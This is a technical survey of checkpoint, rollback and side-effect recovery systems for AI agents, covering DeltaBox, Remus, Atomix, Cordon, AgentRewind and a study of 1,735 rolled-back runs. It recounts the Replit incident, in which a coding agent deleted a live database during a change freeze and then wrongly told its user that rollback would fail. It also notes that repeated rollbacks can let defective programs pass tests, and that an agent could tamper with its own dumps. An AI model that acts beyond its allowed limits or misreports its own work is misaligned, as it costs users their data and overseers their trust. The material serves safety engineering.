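Storing every checkpoint of a long search can still use a lot of memory. DeltaBox deletes checkpoints in branches that the search program has abandoned, which reduced the stored dumps by 46 to 63 per cent in nine searches. It can also optionally skip the dump after a read-only command and rerun the command if the search program returns to that point. Such commands accounted for 62 per cent of 1,689 checkpoints.

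### Waypoint: rolling back a terminal session

Columbia's DAPLab has built a similar tool, described in its *Waypoint* (2026). Waypoint grew out of the lab's *checkpoint-lite* (2025) and likewise tracks file changes with OverlayFS and saves processes with CRIU. It differs from DeltaBox mainly in that it restores a whole terminal session, including background jobs. According to Xu's *StateFork-Waypoint*, preserving the session was the hardest part. A shell is attached to a terminal device in the kernel, and a restored shell can't continue properly unless Waypoint restores that device too.

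The replays by Dong and colleagues measure speed, not whether faster rollback helps an agent solve more tasks. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) has some evidence on this from Terminal-Bench. An agent given 20 independent attempts at each task, with only the best counted, solved under 30 per cent of tasks after more than two hours. A tree search that restored only files did about as well. The same search with Waypoint reached that level in under ten minutes and then exceeded it.

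These results come from a single graph in a blog post that doesn't give the number of repeated runs. The post also has no times for individual checkpoints, which rules out a direct speed comparison with DeltaBox. But Terminal-Bench is a better test than SWE-bench of whether a rollback is complete.

### DeltaBox as a safety measure

Low-overhead checkpoints at every step would let an operator undo the action that went wrong and keep all the work before it. DeltaBox can also undo a single tool call when the harness runs outside the sandbox. For LangGraph, an adapter can make a DeltaBox checkpoint whenever the framework saves its own, so that the files and the conversation roll back together.

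However, DeltaBox restores less than a microVM snapshot does. It rolls back the agent's process and the files in the repository it manages, but not files elsewhere in the microVM, the microVM's kernel or the proxy. If the shop agent edits `discount.py` and also adds a scheduled job in a system directory that sends out customer records every hour, a rollback restores `discount.py` but leaves the job in place. It would also leave a firewall rule that the agent changed in the kernel.

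DeltaBox keeps the templates, the dumps and the program that carries out the rollback in the same microVM as the agent. This saves time because the host has little to do, but an agent with administrator rights in the microVM could kill the templates or alter the dumps. The design is suited to undoing honest mistakes in a search. An operator who suspects an agent of working against them should discard the whole microVM, or restore it from a snapshot that the host keeps where the agent can't change it.

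Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox doesn't roll back network traffic. A search with 27 rollbacks could therefore leave more than two dozen discount codes at the payment company. A search program should block outside services or simulate them, unless something outside the sandbox can hold back or reverse the requests.

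## Remus and the undoable mail server: handling effects that have left the machine

The payment company receives the shop agent's request within a fraction of a second, and no rollback in the sandbox can recall it. Any fault-tolerant system that sends output has the same difficulty. A cash machine, for instance, can restore its memory after a crash but can't take back the notes it has handed out. A 2002 survey of rollback recovery by Elnozahy and colleagues calls this the output-commit problem. The usual rule is that a system should release output only once it will never need to return to a point before that output. If a program produces output at time $t$, and $t_{\text{oldest}}$ is the time of the oldest checkpoint that anyone might still restore, the system can release the output when

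$$t_{\text{oldest}} \ge t$$

Crash recovery uses only the newest complete checkpoint, so output has to wait only until the next checkpoint is complete. An operator who wants the option to undo the last twenty minutes would have to hold all output for twenty minutes.

### Remus: releasing packets after the backup confirms

Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues (2008), in *Remus*, applied this rule to whole virtual machines. Remus keeps a copy of a running virtual machine on a second computer, the backup, and repeats four steps up to 40 times a second:

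1. Remus pauses the virtual machine, copies the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint into a buffer, and lets the machine run on.
2. It sends the buffer to the backup.
3. The backup confirms that it has the complete checkpoint.
4. Remus releases the network packets that the virtual machine produced before the checkpoint.

Incoming packets reach the virtual machine without delay. The backup doesn't run its copy until the first computer fails. In tests with deliberate failures at each step, the backup took over within about a second, and open network connections survived.

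The connections survive because Remus holds back TCP acknowledgments along with other outgoing packets, so the other end resends any data that the backup doesn't have. Remus also avoids duplicate requests after a crash, because the request for a discount code leaves the first computer only after the backup has a checkpoint recording that the agent sent it.

With a checkpoint every 25 milliseconds, a packet waits between 0 and 25 milliseconds for the next checkpoint, then for the time $r$ that copying and confirmation take. The average delay in milliseconds is

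$$\frac{25}{2} + r$$

If $r$ is 10 milliseconds, packets wait 22.5 milliseconds on average and 35 at most. Opening an encrypted connection and sending a request usually takes three outgoing messages, each sent after the reply to the previous one, so the total delay could reach 105 milliseconds. This would hardly affect an agent whose turns last several seconds.

Frequent checkpoints slow the program itself much more. Cully and colleagues measured how much longer it took to build the Linux kernel, and how often Remus managed to make checkpoints of a busy web server:

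| Checkpoints per second, as set | Extra time to build the kernel | Actual time between checkpoints, web server |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 100 ms |
| 20 | 52% | 61 ms |
| 30 | 80% | 49 ms |
| 40 | 103% | 43 ms |

The web server changed its memory faster than Remus could copy it, so checkpoints fell behind schedule and packets were delayed longer. The server's benchmark score fell to just over a quarter of normal, mostly because of this delay. The test computers each had one Pentium 4 processor, and newer hardware would probably do better.

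### Why an agent can't hold everything back

Remus protects against the failure of a computer but not against mistakes, because it copies a software error to the backup like any other change. If the shop agent requests the wrong discount, the packet carrying the request leaves within tens of milliseconds, long before anyone could notice.

Holding requests for longer would give the operator time to object, but it would also delay the replies. The agent can't place its trial order, for example, until the payment company returns the number of the new discount code. When the harness is inside the sandbox, requests to the model also count as output, so holding all output would stop the agent in its first turn. Long holds are practical only for actions whose reply the agent doesn't need, such as sending an email.

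### The undoable mail server

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, took a different approach and accepted that some effects would already be visible. They built a mail server that an operator can return to an earlier time without losing the mail that has arrived since. Suppose the operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and it deletes real messages for several hours. The recovery has three stages:

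1. **Rewind.** A storage system returns the server's whole disk, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter, or changes anything else on the server.
3. **Replay.** A proxy in front of the server sends it all the mail and user requests recorded since the snapshot, and the repaired server handles them again.

The proxy records what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than the resulting changes on disk, because replaying the disk changes would bring the mistake back. Mail programs often refer to messages by numbers that change when a folder changes, so the proxy gives every message a permanent identifier.

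Replay can contradict what users have already seen. The proxy therefore keeps a fingerprint of the text and folder lists it showed them, and compares the fingerprint with the result of the replay. If a message that someone has read is now missing or different, the system puts a message in their mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change. Messages that newly appear need no explanation. If a user deleted a message after reading a version that has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and leave the decision to the user. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept such changes if they were explained, as users already did with virus filters, but they reported no test of this.

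The undoable mail server does hold back output when a delivery fails. A mail server normally sends a bounce message to the sender when it can't deliver something. This one immediately sends a notice that it will keep trying, and delays the final bounce, typically by four hours. If the operator fixes the server in that time, replay delivers the message. Once the final bounce has gone out, replay leaves the message undelivered, because the sender may already have reacted, for example by telephoning. The delay is acceptable here because no program is waiting for the bounce.

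The shop's owner could use the same method if the agent had put a faulty `discount.py` into the live shop. The owner would rewind the shop, correct the file and replay the customers' orders, then write to customers whose price had changed. But the method works only for someone who controls the service and has recorded the requests to it, so the agent's operator can't rewind the payment company's systems.

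### What a remote service can offer

For a service that someone else runs, the operator depends on what that service supports. It may offer one or more of four mechanisms.

An idempotency key is a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without acting a second time. It must store the key in the same step as the change. If the service keeps no such record, the client can't make up for it by saving its own requests, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. If the harness crashes before the reply arrives, its log has no record of whether a payment went through. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), AgentRewind answers repeated outside calls from its own log. It would therefore have the same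 gap.

The key also has to stay the same after a rollback. If a program in the sandbox chooses a random key after the checkpoint, the restored program will probably choose a different one, and the service will treat the payment as new. It's safer to derive the key from something fixed, such as the invoice number, or to have a harness outside the recovery boundary assign it. A stable key prevents a second payment but doesn't correct the first. If the operator rolled back because the amount was wrong, reusing the key would at best return the old result.

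A transaction lets the client make several changes provisionally, then either commit them all or abort them all. Until the client does one or the other, the service has to keep the old values and often has to make other clients wait for the same data, so it may not let a transaction stay open for an hour-long task. After the commit, the client can no longer abort.

A service may also keep its own restore points, from which its owner or a customer can recover older data. These work even if the agent took no precautions, as long as the agent couldn't delete them.

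The last mechanism is compensation, a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one. Database researchers use the term "saga" for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. The service has to offer a suitable action, and the client needs permission to use it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* adds that the compensating action can fail and may not reverse every consequence.

| Mechanism | Payment | Email | Deleted database |
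|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotency key | Prevents a second payment | Prevents a second copy | No help, because one deletion is enough |
| Transaction | The company can reserve the money and collect it later | A draft can wait, but a sent email is final | Can cancel the deletion before the commit |
| Restore point | The company won't rewind its accounts for one customer | Restores the sender's mailbox, not the recipient's | Brings the data back, without later changes |
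| Compensation | A refund, perhaps minus a fee | A correction, which the recipient may read too late | Needs a copy of the data |

### The Replit database

A well-known deletion in July 2025 shows how much a restore point can help. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company that also hosts its users' apps and databases. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

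Lemkin got the data back, though accounts of the recovery differ. Fortune reported that he recovered it "manually". In his own post of July 18, which the news site LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had been wrong and "the rollback did work". Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, also says Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice. A Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. All four accounts could be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself and Replit's software restored the data. None gives the number of records recovered or states whether Lemkin lost any later changes.

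Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, listed database changes and the agent's conversation among the things a rollback would reverse. Neon, which provides the databases, explains that Replit restored the code, the agent's memory and a matching version of the database together. So a rollback could restore the database, and the agent was wrong about its own platform. An operator in this position should check the service's documentation or ask its staff before believing the agent.

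Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This makes accidental deletion less likely but recovery more complicated. According to Replit, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but have to restore the live one separately. Replit's *Data recovery* page lists 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the plan. A restore replaces the live data, so a shop would lose the orders placed since the chosen moment unless it had recorded them elsewhere. Replit warns that the user can then restore to an earlier moment but not a later one. To keep code and data consistent, the user also has to roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and republish it.

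### Tools that hold or reverse an agent's actions

Several recent systems try to choose the right mechanism for each action automatically. A simple starting point is to copy the files before each command that might change them and restore them if the command fails. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that does this and recovered from all 20 failures in a test. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5 per cent, but installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the copy and 6.51 with it, an increase of 39 per cent. The method covers only local files, so Yan proposes that future versions also make compensating calls, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent had started.

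Such a system has to find the right compensating call. SagaLLM (2025) leaves this to the language model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes this approach because the model can invent an action or choose the wrong one when the agent is already in trouble. RAC instead works from a log of what the agent did. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorization, so an agent cannot freely issue refunds in the name of recovery.

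*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines holding with compensation. For each tool, a developer writes a small adapter that specifies whether the tool's effects are reversible. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because the agent needs real confirmations. It holds the email and returns a substitute reply, "queued", to the agent. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email once any earlier work on the same bookings has finished.

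This would suit a search that tries several repairs in the shop. Only the successful attempt would send its emails, and Atomix would cancel the discount codes from the others, though the payment company would still have seen them. A substitute reply wouldn't work for the codes, because Atomix can't generate a code that the payment company would accept.

Atomix blocked all 500 invalid emails and sent all 500 valid ones. This depends on correct adapters, since Atomix would immediately send an email that a developer had marked as reversible. In simulated customer service tasks where each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) without leftover effects, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for most of the alternatives. But a method that restored checkpoints and replayed the work finished 16, so this test shows no clear advantage over checkpoints. Atomix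 also can't guarantee that two held actions both succeed. If it makes one bank transfer and the next fails, it can only report the problem to the operator.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back all outside actions until the whole task has been checked. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarize it and post the summary to colleagues. Each step looks harmless alone, so Cordon records which results each action draws on. It keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an "outbox". If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the messages, each with an idempotency key. After a crash, it resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

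In 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful action before it took effect, compared with 14 for methods based on existing defenses. Chen and colleagues designed both the tasks and Cordon's rules, so the result may not carry over to risks they didn't anticipate. Rollback of local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon can't undo an action after releasing it.

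*Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets the stricter goal that a failed task should leave no invalid side effects. A system can achieve this for files, but not for an email that someone has read. Most systems don't attempt even a local rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that the services themselves have to change, because their designers expected human users, who make few, mostly deliberate requests. It proposes that services accept an identifier for the agent's task, pass it to any other service they call, and be able to reverse everything done under it. It also proposes lightweight private copies of a service's data, called branches. Each agent can work in its own branch before a final step merges its changes and shows any conflicts. Neon already offers branches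 for databases. An agent working in a branch gets real replies without touching live data, so it doesn't have to wait, as it would if a proxy held its requests. A payment company could offer branches of its list of discount codes, but a transfer to another bank would still have to wait for the merge.

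## What went wrong when 1,735 agent runs were rolled back

Ordinary agent frameworks rarely have protections like these. In their August 2026 preprint *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues reviewed 12 checkpoint systems and found none with a general way to tie an agent's checkpoints to its effects on outside services. They then rolled back 1,735 agent runs on five of these systems to measure how often the restored agent no longer matched its files, its surroundings or its own past actions.

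### What a rollback puts together

Wu and colleagues treat an agent as a set of parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the files and a background server. A checkpoint covers some of these parts. After a rollback at time $t_r$, the agent resumes from the combination

$$\widehat{X} = \Big( (s_i)_{i \in K} \oplus (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\ W^{t_r} \Big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of parts inside the recovery boundary, and $s_i$ is the saved state of part $i$. A part outside the boundary has some other state $\rho_j$, which may be newer than the checkpoint if the part kept running or older if it had to restart. $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world at the time of the rollback, and $\oplus$ joins the restored and unrestored parts into one system.

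Suppose LangGraph rolls the shop agent back from turn five to the end of turn three. The conversation now ends at turn three, but the test server still has the trial order from turn five, and the payment company still has the discount code from turn four. Each of these states occurred during the original run, but never all at the same time.

### Five kinds of failure

State is missing if the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent proofreads a report and notes in its conversation that the report is ready to send. The checkpoint includes the conversation but not the report. If the machine crashes and the operator restores the conversation from the checkpoint and the report from last week's backup, the agent sends a version it never proofread.

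State is mismatched if the agent gets back both the report and the conversation but they are inconsistent, for example if it gets today's note with yesterday's report.

Even a complete and consistent checkpoint can contain outdated assumptions about the world. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent has a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company after the checkpoint. When the operator rolls back, this restores the old list, and the agent sends the next document to the former employee.

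A replay can also turn out differently from the original run. Suppose an agent runs a random selection of tests on a program, and one of them finds a defect. The agent crashes before it saves the result. After the rollback, it draws a new selection that leaves out this test and releases the defective program.

Finally, a rollback can make the agent forget an external effect. For example, a cloud provider creates an access key at an agent's request. If a rollback erases the agent's record of the key, the agent asks for another, and the first stays active without anyone keeping track of it. *Always-On Agents* points out that a rollback can also restore a permission that the agent has already used up.

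### How the test worked

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, with DeepSeek-v4 as the language model. They took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which includes tasks with shell commands, databases and a simulated household. The systems were LangGraph, Cline, E2B, CrewAI and Hermes. CrewAI coordinates several agents and saves their progress but not their files. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, saves the workspace files before changing them.

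Wu and colleagues let each run finish, then picked one of its checkpoints at random and restored it with the system's own rollback function. They automated most of the analysis with language-model agents, which worked out what each step had read and changed, listed possible failures, and used the actual rollback to confirm or reject each one. To check whether replays differed, the researchers reran the work after the checkpoint three times with the same restored state and outside conditions.

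### How often each failure occurred

The table gives the number of runs with each failure, out of 347 per system. A run could have more than one.

| | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Mismatched state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Outdated assumptions | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
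| Different replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Forgotten external effects | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

LangGraph and CrewAI don't save files, so about 90 per cent of their runs had missing state. They had no mismatches because each saves all its own data at the same moment. Hermes and Cline do save files, but about 78 per cent of their runs still had missing state and about 70 per cent had mismatches. Cline lets the user restore the files without the conversation, or the reverse. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn from the conversation, however old that version is.

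E2B had no missing or mismatched state inside the sandbox, because it saves the whole virtual machine at once. This result doesn't cover a harness running outside the sandbox. Of E2B's 347 runs, 55 still had outdated assumptions and 175, about half, had differing replays. A larger checkpoint can't prevent these failures, since it doesn't include the outside world or determine the model's next reply.

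The rates measure how often something was wrong after a rollback, not how often the agent then caused harm. Wu and colleagues call these problems security failures, but they counted any state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. So a missing software package could count, although a live agent might reinstall it.

Choosing checkpoints at random probably raised the rates of differing replays and outdated assumptions. After a crash, an operator would normally restore the newest checkpoint, which leaves less work to repeat and less time for the world to have changed. The five systems also make checkpoints at different moments, so the table isn't a ranking. According to Wu and colleagues, for example, CrewAI had no outdated assumptions because its checkpoints came before the agent had relied on anything external.

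Wu and colleagues also inspected every run by hand and found the automated analysis 99.5 per cent accurate. About 40 of its 1,166 reports of missing state were false alarms, and it overlooked about four forgotten effects. This manual check is good evidence that the software applied their definitions correctly, but it doesn't test whether the definitions are too broad. All the runs used a single model, which also helped to analyze them, and another model might have acted differently after a rollback.

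The 2.3 per cent figure for forgotten effects is low mainly because few tasks had lasting effects on outside services, and most involved local files, databases or simulations. An agent that pays invoices and sends emails all day would have many more effects to forget. Wu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can cause these failures deliberately. For example, an attack can make Cline act on an outdated assumption, though it made no outdated assumptions in the benchmark runs.

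### Why a replay takes a different path

The model can reply differently to the same conversation even with sampling turned off, because of the batch effects described earlier. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch a request joins. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that researchers have found such differences in final answers and generated code.

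Wu and colleagues appear to have counted a run if any of its three replays differed in a way that mattered. A single rollback would then go differently less often than 67.7 per cent of the time. If every replay had the same chance $p$ of differing, then

$$1 - (1 - p)^3 = 0.677 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p \approx 0.31$$

Some tasks are more predictable than others, which would make the average chance for one replay higher than this. It should be between 31 and 68 per cent.

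Small differences in the model's output matter most when the restored conversation leaves the next step undecided. Wu and colleagues found that replays diverged when the saved state didn't specify the order of steps, what counted as success, or which software was available. A harness can narrow the range of possible actions by saving a definite plan and a definite test for success.

Vague wording also causes outdated assumptions. The runs contained 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on context, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent notes on Friday that a sale "ends today" and the operator restores the note on Monday, the agent may leave the discount running for another day. Writing the date instead would avoid this.

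A framework can also save the results of unpredictable steps. LangChain advises LangGraph users to put operations such as random number generation into separate steps, so that a resumed run can reuse the saved results. After a crash, this helps only with steps that had already finished. It doesn't help with steps that LangGraph reruns after a deliberate return to an earlier checkpoint, and LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that their results may differ.

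Repeated rollbacks can also turn a check into a game of chance. Suppose a randomized test catches a certain defect 80 per cent of the time. The defective program passes a single test with a probability of 20 per cent, but the chance that it passes at least one of five is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

An agent that rolls back to before a test each time its program fails could therefore get a defective program approved without intending to cheat. The harness can prevent this by keeping failed test results outside the recovery boundary, where a rollback doesn't erase them.

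### Acting first or recording first

Wu and colleagues tested whether choosing carefully when the harness records an action can prevent forgotten effects. They used 96 short workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. They built two versions of each, one that acted and then saved a checkpoint recording the action, and one that saved the record before acting. They placed a fault between the action and the save, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. The table shows how many workflows then repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that hadn't.

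| Action | Workflows | Failed when acting first | Failed when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

Suppose the program pays an invoice first and records the payment afterwards. Whether it crashes just before or just after paying, the latest checkpoint is the same and lists the invoice as unpaid. The restored agent should pay only if the crash came before the payment, but it can't tell that from the checkpoint, so it risks paying twice if it pays.

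Recording the payment before making it has the opposite problem. The checkpoint lists the invoice as paid even if the program crashed before paying it, so the agent may never pay it. A more careful program could first record that it is about to pay. That record would show the restored agent that the payment is uncertain, but the agent would still have to check with the payment company whether it went through.

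Asking the company isn't always enough either, because the original request may still be on its way. The company correctly answers that it has received no payment, the agent pays again, and then the delayed request arrives. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that, for a service without idempotency keys, no method based on checking alone can rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. In its tests of recent models with simulated services, the six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5 per cent of cases when the first request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, but in 56 per cent when the request was delayed. Across several kinds of fault, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent when every service accepted idempotency keys.

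Wu and colleagues put the fault at the worst moment in every workflow, so 90 and 93 out of 96 don't indicate how often crashes cause such errors. If a payment and its record are two seconds apart in a 20-minute task, a crash at a random time has a 1 in 600 chance of falling between them. A deliberate rollback can cause the same error without falling in that gap. If the operator returns to a checkpoint from before both the payment and its record, the agent has no record of the payment, whichever came first.

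Ordinary failures also appear to cause the problem, not just badly timed crashes. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for shopping, email and other tasks. The agents wrote programs that made several changes in a row. Some programs failed after their first changes had taken effect, and the agent usually rewrote the program and repeated those changes.

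In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent went on to do harm that remained at the end of the run. In 20 of the 30, it duplicated an earlier action. In the others, it deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Adjusted for how Trofimov and Novikov chose their sample, the rate of harm is 24.6 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 15.6 to 34.4 per cent. More than half of the cases came from one small model, and nearly all involved the shopping app, so the rate may be higher or lower for other agents.

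No operator rolled these agents back, so they still had a record of the failed program. An agent without that record would probably repeat even more of its actions. Trofimov and Novikov also had a small model label its operations with identifiers, which work like idempotency keys. This didn't measurably reduce harm in their 17 test cases, because the model gave a repeated operation a new identifier. That is another reason to have the harness assign the keys.

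### AgentRewind: restoring the conversation with the files

AgentRewind, the system by Zhuang and colleagues, avoids mismatches between the conversation and the files by restoring both to the same point. It logs every model reply and tool result, and saves the workspace after each one. If the agent gets stuck, a rewind takes four steps:

1. The agent asks for a list of earlier points to which it can return. Each entry summarizes what the agent did next and which files changed.
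2. The agent picks a point and writes a summary of the failed attempt, including ideas that turned out to be wrong and alternatives to try.
3. AgentRewind stops the harness, restores the files and starts a new harness. It rebuilds the conversation up to the chosen point from the log, without calling the model or running any tools.
4. It adds the summaries of all failed attempts so far to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

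The earlier part of the task comes from the log, so it can't turn out differently or repeat its external effects. The agent does new work after the chosen point, and the summaries are meant to change how that work goes.

In one test, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then create a catalog of image files. Six of the files had been damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. Without a rewind, the agent couldn't recreate the exact originals. When it restarted from the beginning after each failure, it got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point before it made the catalog, kept the repairs and used the correct setting.

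Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each from the same state, once with AgentRewind and once without. AgentRewind rescued 30 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent without it. Most still failed even with AgentRewind, so returning to an earlier point often isn't enough.

Agents can get part of the benefit without checkpoints by restarting from the beginning with notes on past failures. On the 82 engineering tasks described earlier, GPT-5.4 solved 78 per cent this way, achieving more than half of AgentRewind's gain over carrying on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, restarting solved only 70.8 per cent of tasks, fewer than carrying on did.

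Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, leaves the whole conversation in place after a rollback. It adds a notice that the rollback has happened, with a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. This doesn't interfere with the harness's own methods of shortening the conversation, and the agent keeps any record of its external effects. However, mistaken conclusions from the abandoned attempt stay in the conversation. In the tests of incomplete versions of AgentRewind, leaving the conversation in place removed most of the benefit, though the result might differ with Planarian's notice.

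AgentRewind doesn't restore running processes, so a rewind can leave the shop's test server running code from the abandoned attempt. It also doesn't check whether the outside world has changed. The agent can remember an external effect of the abandoned attempt only if it mentioned that effect in its summary. If a project's Git repository is at the top level of the workspace, AgentRewind restores the project's files but not the repository's history, so an agent that has rewritten the history would then have the old files with the new history.
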